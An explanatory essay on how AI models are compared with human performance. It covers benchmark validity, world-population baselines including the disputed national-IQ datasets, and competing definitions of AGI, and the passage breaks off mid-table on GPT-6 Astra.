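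Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as people do, so the questionnaires seemed sound in that respect. But many answers changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

The scores also didn't match the models' behaviour. Models that seemed less sexist or racist on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in the practical task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, but its reference letters for women contained many words about warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can affect hiring. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter may not.

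The study describes the negative correlations as ranging from weak to strong. Its comparison with behaviour covers only 16 models from five families, so a weak correlation could easily be due to chance. It also uses only one practical task for each trait, and another might have given a different result. It gives good reason not to predict a model's behaviour from these questionnaires, but it can't establish that low scores generally go with worse behaviour.

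Some evidence supports using personality tests on AI models. Jung and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found one such test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. But the study's researchers had told the models to play randomly chosen characters, so the result may depend on the characters.

Findings about attitudes and personality apply only partly to ability tests. An AI can reject a sexist statement regardless of how it behaves elsewhere, but it can't reliably solve unfamiliar mathematics problems without a working method. For ability tests, it matters more how well a high score predicts performance on other tasks.

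### From an exam score to other abilities

In people, abilities tend to be correlated, so an exam result is a useful guide to abilities the exam didn't test. Suppose exam scores have a correlation of 0.5 with some other ability, and the two are jointly normal. People who score two standard deviations above the mean on the exam will average one standard deviation above the mean in the other ability, and each has about an 88% chance of being better at it than the average person. These figures depend on a correlation among people, so they don't apply to an AI.

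As with people, AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Sühr and colleagues point out that this may only reflect how much computing power developers used to train each model. Whatever the cause, the pattern helps predict which of two models will be better at a new task, but not whether either will be better than a person.

MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* reports on research which found that people generalise from a model's answers as they would from a person's. This fails because models don't have people's patterns of expertise. Good answers from a large model could lead people to expect it to succeed on related questions that it then got wrong.

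An exam can test whether a person understands a concept with only a few questions if people who misunderstand it nearly always get at least one wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such a test is valid for AI only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. A model with different misunderstandings could answer every question correctly and still fail to apply the concept elsewhere.

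An AI model that beats the average student on one part of an exam may do worse than the average student on another. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with medical students on 7,485 questions that aren't freely available to the public. In the exam students take after their second year, Mistral Large 3 got 94% of the text-only questions right, while the students averaged 71%. On questions with images, the model scored 46% and the students 64%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only about 2 points lower on questions with images than on text-only ones.

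### Failures on easy tasks in 2026

Larger gaps appear on some tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced 85 image puzzles that require repeated looking, such as following a tangled rope and listing the labels along it. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of the six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. AI agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%.

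Three people are too few to establish an average, but their scores ranged only from 94.1% to 97.6%. A larger sample would be very unlikely to average near 10%. Newer models may do much better, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3.

The newest models still make some elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions. Models had to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that had no steam rising from them, for example, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on this stricter measure, 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First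 Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

The questions overstate how often AI fails at easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that seemed absurd to get wrong and that one or more of five earlier models had missed at least once in four tries. Requiring consistency would also lower people's scores. Someone with a 97% chance of answering each of four questions correctly would get all four right 89% of the time, if the errors were independent. On single attempts, the best models may well match the average person on these questions.

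The mistakes still show why an exam score can't replace testing the other abilities directly. Kelly and colleagues contrast these mistakes with AI's recent achievements, such as a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. Nobody would need to check whether students who had won gold there could count coffee mugs, but an AI's ability to count them has to be tested separately.

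### Claims about performance alone

Many claims about AI don't depend on a test measuring the same trait in people and AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered over 99% of the text-only questions in the second-year German exam, compared with the students' 71%. It therefore beat the average student on those questions, even if it answered them in a completely different way. An employer can likewise find out whether an AI does a particular accounting task better than the staff without deciding whether it is intelligent.

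This reply is enough to defend claims about the tasks researchers tested and new questions of the same kind, but not the claim that Gemini would be a better doctor than the average student, because a doctor's work includes much that the exam leaves out. Sühr and colleagues accept benchmarks as a way to rank models trained on the same data. They object to treating the scores as measurements of intelligence and to assuming that an AI's lead over people on one task will carry over to another.

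Even an overall score on a broad benchmark depends on how its makers combined the tasks. MMLU, a 57-subject exam, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. If every question counts equally, a ten-point gain in law raises the total almost six times as much as the same gain in chemistry. This scoring rule is consistent, but it gives no reason to think that law is a better indicator of general intelligence than chemistry.

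Google DeepMind's framework is much broader. Burnell and colleagues measure what a system accomplishes, whatever mechanism it uses, and test ten areas of ability separately, so they don't have to infer social skills from a mathematics score. Their approach can support the claim that an AI outperforms a certain share of people on a broad set of tasks in each area.

The same problem arises within each area if a few tasks have to represent a whole ability such as perception. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97% of the image questions in the second-year medical exam right, but less than 10.6% of the puzzles by Zhang and colleagues. Its percentile for perception would depend heavily on which kind of task the test included. Burnell and colleagues recognise that tests may not isolate the intended ability, and say developers must still test a system in the setting where people will use it.

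### Are the same questions hard for people and AI?

If people and AI found the same questions difficult, that would be some evidence that a test works similarly in both. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models, up to the original GPT-4, on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models generally made more mistakes on questions that people considered harder. But they also failed some very easy ones, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions.

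Newer studies also find a partial match. *RIDE* (2025) compared people's difficulty ratings for 2,000 mathematics questions with the accuracy of 35 models and found a correlation of −0.52, so models tended to do worse on questions that people rated harder. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between people's and models' scores across 19 combinations of task and language. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts failed.

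Cirkel and colleagues had much more human data, from 119,878 exam sittings. The correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was only 0.32 in the second-year exam and 0.33 in the fifth-year one, perhaps partly because the best models made so few mistakes. The table shows results for the fifth-year exam.

| Text-only questions | Number | Students' average | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
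| All | 3,244 | 75% | 98% |
| Hard for students (30% or fewer answered correctly) | 197 | 19% | 96% |
| Hard for AI (at least two leading models were wrong) | 323 | 63% | 80% |

The two hard groups shared only 40 questions, about twice as many as expected by chance. The low AI score in the last row partly results from choosing questions that models got wrong. The middle row doesn't have this problem, because its questions were chosen using only students' results.

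That row allows a rough check of measurement invariance. In the Rasch model, a harder question reduces everyone's odds of success (the number of right answers per wrong answer) by the same factor. Between the first row and the second, students' odds fall from about 3 to 0.24, a factor of 12, while GPT-5.4's odds fall from about 50 to 24, a factor of 2. These factors are imprecise because they come from averages over many questions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The questions hardest for students were not correspondingly hard for GPT-5.4, so one set of question difficulties doesn't fit both.

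Researchers have also compared effort in people and models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and the length of this text gives a rough measure of how much work a question takes. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) studied abductive reasoning, the search for the best explanation of some facts, and found that models wrote more on questions that took people longer, even after allowing for question length. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match when the task involved made-up words.

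Even a close match between the questions that are hard for people and those that are hard for an AI wouldn't prove that they share an ability. A sum with more steps gives both a person and a program more chances to make a mistake. The match does suggest that an AI will probably make more mistakes on questions people find hard than on questions they find easy. It doesn't show that an AI that can solve problems most people can't will also solve every problem that most people can.

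## Could a baseline represent the whole world's population?

No published study appears to have given one test to a representative sample of the world's population. Testing 5,000 people chosen at random would be enough to estimate the share who can solve a question to within about 1.4 percentage points. But there is no list of the world's people to draw from, many of them are hard to reach, and the test would have to work in thousands of languages and for people who can't read. Researchers have instead tried to combine existing tests and, recently, to have language models estimate the missing results.

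### Putting 159 countries on one scale

The best worldwide evidence concerns teenagers. *Global Universal Basic Skills* (Gust, Hanushek and Woessmann, 2022) estimates that at least two-thirds of young people in 159 countries, home to 98% of the world's population, lack basic skills in mathematics and science. The share is 94% in sub-Saharan Africa and 89% in South Asia, compared with 24% in North America.

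They define "basic skills" as the skills people need to take part effectively in a modern economy. They count pupils as having these skills if they have fully mastered the lowest of the six levels in PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. Pupils at that level can follow a routine procedure when the question is clear, the setting is familiar and all the necessary information is given. The cut-off is 420 points in mathematics and 410 in science, on a scale where pupils in OECD countries average 500 with a standard deviation of 100. This is a standard of school-style skill, so a child trader in Kolkata who calculates prices correctly but fails written division might not meet it.

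PISA and its version for poorer countries cover only 37% of the world's population, so the researchers needed other evidence for the rest.

| Evidence | Countries | Share of world population | How the results reach the PISA scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISA, including PISA for Development | 90 | 37% | Directly |
| TIMSS, another international school test | 14 | 7% | Conversion based on countries that took both tests |
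| Regional tests in Latin America and Africa | 20 | 5% | The same, but with far fewer countries in common |
| PISA in parts of India and China | 2 | 36% | Extension from a few regions to the whole country |
| No comparable test | 33 | 13% | Prediction from income, school enrolment and region |

TIMSS measures mathematics and science in the fourth and eighth years of school. To convert its scores, Gust and colleagues took the countries that had sat both tests and assumed that their pupils had the same spread of skill on each:

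PISA score = PISA mean + PISA standard deviation × (TIMSS score − TIMSS mean) ÷ TIMSS standard deviation

Suppose pupils in those countries averaged 500 on TIMSS with a standard deviation of 100, and 480 on PISA with a standard deviation of 90. A pupil who scored 400 on TIMSS, one standard deviation below the mean, would get a PISA score of 390, which is below the cut-off for basic skills.

The conversion works only if the two tests measure the same skills. Average scores on the two tests had a correlation of about 0.9 across the 32 countries that took recent rounds of both, which supports this assumption. The conversion is less certain in Africa, where it depends on a single country for each group, Zambia for the southern and eastern countries and Senegal for the French-speaking ones. But when another project linked the French-speaking countries' test to TIMSS through shared questions, the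 results were almost identical.

### India, China and children out of school

Two Indian states, Tamil Nadu and Himachal Pradesh, took the 2009 PISA test and averaged about 348 points. In a separate test of over 100,000 Indian pupils, Tamil Nadu scored almost exactly the national average in mathematics. Researchers therefore used Tamil Nadu's PISA results, with a very small adjustment, to represent India, and estimated that 85% of Indian pupils lack basic skills.

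China is harder to estimate, because only its richer areas have taken part in PISA. A national survey in 2013 and 2014 gave a different test to 5,574 pupils across China and 587 in Shanghai, which had also taken PISA. Using Shanghai as the link, Gust and colleagues estimated that 14% of Chinese pupils lack basic skills, or 18% of all Chinese children of that age once those out of school are included. Skills in rural China could be much worse than this suggests. If rural pupils did as well as those in rural Vietnam, the figure would be 19% for all Chinese children and 67.6% for the world. If they did as badly as those in rural Cambodia, it would be 69% for China and 74.1% for the world.

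For the 33 countries without a comparable test, the researchers predicted results from income per person, secondary-school enrolment, and the results of countries in the same region and income group. Among countries with test results, this formula accounts for 86% of the variation. Countries whose governments avoid international tests may have worse schools than the formula predicts, but there is no direct way to check.

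About 36% of the world's children of secondary-school age are not enrolled in school at that level. The researchers assumed that these children perform, on average, at the 25th percentile of pupils in their own country. They based this on evidence that in five poorer countries, the median 15-year-old who had left school scored at the 33rd percentile of those still enrolled, and that in a survey of mostly rich countries, young people who had dropped out scored, on average, at the 14th percentile of those who hadn't. The estimated share of the world's children without basic skills changes little if the assumption is varied, from 68.5% at the 15th percentile to 65.9% at the 35th.

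The two-thirds estimate is stable because it depends only on how many people fall below a low cut-off, and most pupils in the poorest countries are well below it. A child there who scores 250 and one who scores 350 both count as lacking basic skills, so a large error in estimating either score doesn't change the estimate. Such an error would change the average, the figure a human baseline for AI usually reports.

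Gust and colleagues estimate that the world's pupils average about 382 points. An AI system that scored 450 would be below the average pupil in OECD countries but above the estimated average worldwide. The 382 figure covers only children in school, so an average for all children would probably be lower. The estimate also depends on PISA's questions being about equally hard everywhere, which critics dispute. The data are ageing too, as some of the African results date from between 2006 and 2011 and the latest PISA round included was from 2018. Euronews' *Pupils getting worse at reading, maths and science, PISA study shows* (2026) reports falling scores in the results published that September.

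None of this measures adults, who make up most of the world's population and may have forgotten much of what they learned at school. Some comparable data on adults exist. *Cross-national harmonization of cognitive measures across HRS HCAP (USA) and LASI-DAD (India)* put scores from studies of older people in the two countries on common scales for memory and language. According to the paper, researchers still need to account for differences in how each study chose its participants.

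### The dispute over "national IQ" datasets

In 2002 the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen tried another way of covering the world, compiling many separate studies into what they presented as the average IQ of each country. Their dataset shows how badly a compilation of existing results can go wrong. Lynn, who called himself a "scientific racist", and others later revised it.

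Some of the samples were unsuitable. Gonthier notes that for Equatorial Guinea, Lynn and Vanhanen used the average IQ at a school in Spain for people with disabilities and brain damage. Rebecca Sear, a professor of psychology at Brunel University of London, told Retraction Watch (*Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*) that the samples for some countries contained too many children or rural residents. She thinks the dataset has no scientific merit.

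Researchers who start from much the same literature can reach very different averages, depending on which samples they accept. Lynn and Gerhard Meisenberg put the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa at 68, while a team led by the statistician Jelte Wicherts put it at about 80. Lynn and Meisenberg said that many of the other team's samples came from elites, who would raise the average. This is a reasonable concern in countries where few children reach secondary school. But in *The dangers of unsystematic selection methods and the representativeness of 46 samples*, Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas argue that Lynn and Meisenberg applied their rules inconsistently and seem to have rejected some samples as unrepresentative because the scores were high.

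Choosing samples by their results makes the conclusion circular. Suppose five samples have average scores of 66, 70, 74, 82 and 88, for an overall average of 76. Someone who expects a low figure and removes the two highest samples as "elite" gets 70, which then seems to confirm the expectation. Wicherts and colleagues instead had independent raters check each sample against specific criteria, such as whether the original researchers had drawn it at random.

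The tests weren't comparable either, because the studies used different ones in different decades. Both teams expressed the results on British norms and corrected for the Flynn effect, the rise in scores over time. That rise has varied between countries and tests, so the right size of the correction is uncertain. Even with better samples, an average of 68 or 80 couldn't be taken as a measure of how intelligent people are, because unfamiliar materials and lack of schooling can lower everyone's score in a country.

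The dataset also has defenders, including Russell Warne, who co-wrote the study that found a general factor of intelligence in 31 countries. One argument for it is that its figures agree with other data. *Blessed are the Nations with High Levels of Schizophrenia* compared a later version, by Lynn and David Becker, with the World Bank's harmonised school-test scores and found a correlation of 0.854 across 109 countries.

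A correlation that high means the figures aren't random, but it doesn't show whether their level is right, because it would still be 0.854 if every country's IQ were ten points too low. Both sets of scores may also largely reflect schooling. Anyone who needs only a rough ranking of countries could use the school tests instead. Wicherts told Retraction Watch that Becker had fixed some problems but the newer version had "inherited many of the fundamental flaws" of the original. He advises researchers not to use it until someone has rigorously validated it.

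Journals have begun to act on these criticisms. In December 2023 *Heliyon* attached an editorial note to Gaygısız and Lajunen's 2022 paper on corruption, saying that researchers no longer considered the IQ data a valid basis for the paper's findings. In 2024 *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* retracted a 2010 paper that had used the dataset to link national IQ with infectious disease. Its authors accepted some of the flaws but maintained that their conclusions were reliable, according to Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* (2024). Christopher Hassall, who had published a similar analysis in another journal, said his conclusions were the same when he used PISA scores instead of IQs.

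Most papers based on the dataset remain in print. Sear has listed 174 studies that use it and has written to 18 journals, but by November 2025 only two papers had been retracted as a result. Elsevier, whose journals published more than 100 of Lynn's papers, announced a review in December 2024 and said about a year later that it was nearly finished.

### Asking language models about everyone else

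Romero and colleagues, whose criticism of convenience samples applies to most AI baselines, propose using language models to estimate how the whole world would have done on questions that some group of people has already answered. They use these estimates to build scales for rating AI systems. They aim to provide a human reference for benchmarks that no representative group of people has taken.

They start by labelling what each question demands, using a framework called ADeLe, published in 2025. It has 18 scales for demands such as quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. A language model rates each question on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The ratings don't depend on how many people answered the question correctly.

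The next step is to estimate the world's success rate. In one PISA question, the number of steps a man takes per minute, divided by the length of his pace in metres, is 140, and pupils have to calculate the walking speed of Bernard, whose paces are 0.80 metres long. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute, so he covers 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19% of the pupils solved it. The researchers gave a language model the question, this success rate and a description of the pupils, and asked it what share of all people alive in 2025 would succeed under similar conditions, allowing for differences in age, education and health, and for what people forget after leaving school.

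They did this for text-only questions from PISA, TIMSS and three other tests, using five models, including GPT-5 Chat and DeepSeek v3.1. They worded each request in 27 ways to check that the answers didn't depend on the phrasing.

They then turn the estimated success rate, *p*, into a level of difficulty:

L = −log_B(p)

Each step up the scale divides the success rate by the base, *B*. With a base of 10, everyone succeeds at level 0, one person in ten at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2. The original ADeLe scales assumed a base of roughly 10 for every ability.

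Suppose 70% of pupils in OECD countries solve a question, and a model estimates that 35% of the world's people would. With a base of 10, the level rises from −log₁₀(0.70) = 0.15 for the pupils to −log₁₀(0.35) = 0.46 for the world. The question hasn't changed, but it counts as harder because fewer people in the larger population can solve it. (The paper also contains a version of the formula that adds half a level to every result.)

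Romero and colleagues found that a base of 10 didn't suit every ability, so they fitted a separate one for each. To fit the base for knowledge, for example, they selected the questions whose highest demand was for knowledge and averaged their estimated difficulty at each labelled level. They drew a straight line through these averages and calculated the base from its slope, *m*, as *B* = 10^*m*. A steep slope means the success rate falls quickly from one labelled level to the next. The table applies some of the fitted bases to the same invented question.

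| Scale | Base | Level if 70% succeed | Level if 35% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 31.95 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Original assumption | 10 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 0.64 | 1.90 |

If the bases are right, they allow much more precise claims than "human-level". On the knowledge scale, 1 person in 5.08³, or about 131, would succeed on questions at level 3. An AI system that reliably answered such questions would be doing what fewer than 1% of people could. The researchers report that, on their adjusted scales, current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

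The fitted bases are unreliable, however. Each line is fitted to at most five points, one for each level. For social cognition the slope was negative, which would mean questions labelled harder were easier for people. The researchers attribute this to having too few examples. The lines also don't start at zero, although the simple formula assumes they do. At level 1 in quantitative reasoning, the fitted line implies that no more than about 20% of people succeed, while the formula with a base of 1.74 gives 57%. The base alone is therefore not enough to convert a level into a share of humanity.

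### Checking the estimates

The researchers had no true world sample, so they tested their method on a smaller version of the problem. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked it to predict the rate among everyone who had taken the test. They knew the actual overall rate, so they could measure the prediction's error. They also measured the error from using the subgroup's own rate unadjusted.

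| | Reasoning test (ICAR) | School test (TIMSS) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error after adjustment, five models | 0.030 to 0.043 | 0.121 to 0.164 |
| Average error without adjustment | 0.068 | 0.129 |
| Correlation with the true rates after adjustment | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Correlation without adjustment | 0.95 | 0.83 |

An error of 0.03 means the prediction was off by three percentage points on average. On ICAR, a free online reasoning test, all five models' predictions were more accurate than the unadjusted figures. But the people who took the test were fairly alike. In its largest original sample, about three-quarters lived in the United States and most were students. Predicting the results of such a sample from one part of it is much easier than predicting the results of the whole world's population.

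On TIMSS, which covers dozens of countries, the adjustment mostly made the estimates worse. Only two of the five models reduced the error, both by less than one percentage point. All five models' estimates correlated less closely with the questions' actual difficulty than the unadjusted figures did. These correlations aren't fully comparable, because the unadjusted one is an average over separate countries, while the adjusted ones seem to pool all the countries together. The comparison of errors doesn't have this problem, and it gives little reason to prefer the models' estimates. Romero and colleagues say better models and calibration could plausibly improve the weaker TIMSS results.

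An error of this size matters on the adjusted scales. If the true world success rate on the invented question is within 12 points of 35%, the question's level in quantitative reasoning could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.7.

The method also worked better for some countries than for others. The researchers sorted the TIMSS countries into two clusters by how well a model had done. In the first, which included the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.59. In the second, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was 0.02, so the predictions gave almost no indication of which questions were hard. The average error was only slightly higher in the second cluster, at 0.151 compared with 0.138 in the first.

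The researchers attribute this pattern to cultural distance from the English-speaking world, and write that the error grows with that distance. The evidence for this is only suggestive. They grouped the countries by the model's performance, which guaranteed a difference between the clusters, and they didn't measure cultural distance separately. For Finland, which is in the second cluster, they suggest that the model misjudged the order in which schools teach topics. The failures are still worrying for a world baseline, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method did best. Language models' survey answers also resemble those of Western populations.

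Estimates that extend a tested group's results to the whole world cannot be checked against a correct answer, and they vary widely between models. UK Biobank, a health study of Britons aged 40 to 69, includes 13 short reasoning questions. DeepSeek v3.1's estimates of the world's success rates on these questions differed from the British rates by an average of 18 percentage points, and Grok 3's differed by 41. The two models' estimates were therefore at least 23 points apart on average, although both models received the same information.

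An AI system could be above the world average according to one model and below it according to another. Testing even a few hundred randomly chosen people in several countries that are difficult to model would give a better idea of which estimates to trust.

### Who counts as the world?

A perfect sample of everyone alive would include newborn babies. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that counting babies and people with age-related cognitive decline could make "human-level" an easier standard for AI to reach than one based on healthy, educated people. On a written test, the result also depends on whether researchers give people who can't read a score of zero, leave them out, or read the questions aloud to them.

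In an invented example, 8% of the world's people are under 5 and score 0 on a written reasoning test, and 17% are aged 5 to 14 and average 20. Another 10% are older but can't read, so they score 0, though they would average 40 if someone read them the questions. 1% have dementia and average 5, and the remaining 64% average 50. An AI system scores 45.

| Who is included | Human average | Is the AI above it? |
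|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 35 | Yes |
| Everyone aged 5 or over | 39 | Yes |
| Everyone aged 15 or over | 43 | Yes |
| The same people, with questions read aloud to those who can't read | 48 | No |
| People aged 15 or over who can read and don't have dementia | 50 | No |

Leaving out babies is easy to justify, because nobody who asks whether an AI reasons better than the average person means to include them. Where to draw the line for older children is less obvious. Leaving out people with dementia changes the average little in this example, because there are few of them, but it would matter more in a baseline for people over 80.

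People who can't read are the hardest case. Giving them a zero is right if the test is meant to measure what people can do with written text, but wrong if it is meant to measure reasoning. Excluding them would leave out many of the people with the least schooling. Reading the questions aloud is fairer, though it makes long questions harder to remember. Google DeepMind's proposal to test only adults with at least an upper secondary education avoids most of these decisions, but the resulting baseline would not represent everyone.

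Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each country. India and China make up 36% of the world average if every person counts equally, but 1.3% if each of the 159 countries in Gust and colleagues' study does. Romero and colleagues note that large countries can dominate a world average, so that it fails to reflect small countries and minorities. But weighting countries equally would make one Estonian count as much as about a thousand Indians, which is hard to defend in an average of human beings.

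The weights also depend on which age group is counted. Gust and colleagues weighted countries by their number of children under 15, which suits a study of young people. This gives sub-Saharan Africa, where the population is young, more influence than it would have in an average of the world's adults.

Romero and colleagues reply that the choice of reference population matters less than it seems. They compare it to choosing the length of the metre. Once the scale is fixed, researchers can place any group of people or AI system on it. In the invented example, they could report that the AI scores 45, adults who can read average 50 and everyone alive averages 35, without deciding which group is the average human. A headline claim that the AI beats the average human would still depend on that decision.

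## Which human standard should a claim of general intelligence use?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he left users to decide whether Astra itself met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). About two weeks later, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called it premature to declare that AGI had arrived (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Both men work for companies with a stake in the answer. They could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because definitions of the term compare AI with different people.

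The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) was vague from the start. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wanted machines that could work in "any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". That leaves open whose intelligence he meant. Legg suggested the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He meant it as the name of a research field, but people soon began asking when AGI would arrive, and they meant different things by it.

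### From the typical person to the top professional

Legg now uses a fairly low standard. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a Google DeepMind podcast interview, he says a "minimal AGI" would be able to "at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". To test this, he would first give the system a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which researchers know how people typically perform. The system would fail the test if it failed any one of them. Then a team, free to examine the system's inner workings, would spend a month or more looking for another mental task that people can typically do and the system can't. If the team found none, Legg would consider the system a minimal AGI. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human thought, including the invention of new theories in physics.

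In a social media post, Legg worded his standard differently, as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. "Virtually all" would allow a few failures, which his two-stage test does not. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus objects that this wording moved the goalposts from the definition the two men had discussed in public a year earlier.

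*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this standard into ten areas, based on a theory of intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of mental tests. Each area is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with full marks in every area except long-term memory storage would score 90, so a high total can hide a missing ability.

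*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI without specifying how much schooling makes someone well educated, or in which country. Its sample questions ask who is president of the United States, what the Congress of Vienna was for, and what shape a molecule of sulphur tetrafluoride has. A well-educated adult in Jakarta might miss the second, and most well-educated adults anywhere would probably miss the third. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing proposals, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for naming the people it refers to, but notes that it leaves unclear whether a system may wait for instructions or has to act on its own.

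In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI framework, which compares AI with people who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with the writing of adults who are literate and fluent in English. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the levels: a "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of these adults, an "expert" one is "at least 90th percentile of skilled adults", and a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th. Meeting these standards can be much harder than matching a typical person, since an AI that drafts contracts as well as the median lawyer drafts them better than nearly every adult.

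ARC Prize focuses more on learning than on existing skills, defining AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". "A human" could mean a typical person or the person most gifted at each skill. On the second reading, an AGI would have to be able to learn everything that any mathematician, composer or chess champion has learned, which no single person could do.

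The highest standard comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 survey of forecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to, among other things, "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee" in every mainly non-physical occupation. No person reaches that level in all of these occupations, and only one professional in ten reaches it in their own.

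Even one organisation can use several standards. The DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This definition sounds closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI, although he is one of the institute's three directors.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

Google DeepMind has also published the most detailed plan for testing AI against people, in which Burnell and colleagues (March 2026) divide cognition into ten faculties.

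| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in sights, sounds and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements or computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Gaining new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Keeping information and finding it again later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
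| Executive functions | Planning, self-restraint and switching between approaches |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Understanding social situations and responding suitably |

The last two combine several of the others. Solving a problem at work, for instance, can require memory, reasoning and planning together.

In the first stage of the protocol, the AI system attempts many tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability, so that a failure shows which ability is weak. Developers should keep the tasks secret so that systems can't learn the answers in advance, and an outside organisation should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from very easy to the limits of human ability and come in several formats, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions and badly when it must write its own answers.

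In the second stage, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks. In the third, researchers work out the system's percentile on each faculty, without combining the ten into one score. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues don't say which of these profiles would count as AGI. Under the assumptions used earlier, only about 1 in 11 people would be above the median on all ten.

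The schooling condition is equivalent to finishing high school in the United States, a level chosen to reflect the demands of real situations. The paper gives no figure for the share of the world's adults who meet this condition. But about 36% of today's children of secondary-school age are not enrolled at that level, and earlier generations generally had less schooling, so the condition probably excludes more than a third of adults.

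How much this raises the standard depends on how closely schooling and scores are related. Suppose 60% of the world's adults qualify, and an AI system scores exactly at their median. If schooling made no difference to scores, the system would also be at the 50th percentile of all adults. If everyone who qualified outscored everyone who didn't, the system would be at the 70th percentile, because it would outscore the excluded 40% as well as half of the other 60%. The true figure would lie between the two, and probably above 50, since schooling raises test scores.

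The protocol tests a whole AI system, including any built-in tools, which can change what a task measures. If a system can search the internet, a question about a historical event tests its search ability rather than its memory, so Burnell and colleagues want the human participants to have the same tools. They also measure speed separately from the ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues instead make speed one of their ten areas, with the same weight as reasoning. Faster chips could therefore raise a system's score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition without changing its ten percentiles under Burnell and colleagues' protocol.

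### How GPT-6 Astra measures up

No one appears to have published results from the full protocol for any AI system. Burnell and colleagues say metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests. GPT-6 Astra can still be checked, at least roughly, against the five definitions.

| Human standard | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical person (Legg's minimal AGI) | No, in Legg's view | In September he still gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 |
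| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Unknown | No published score on their ten areas |
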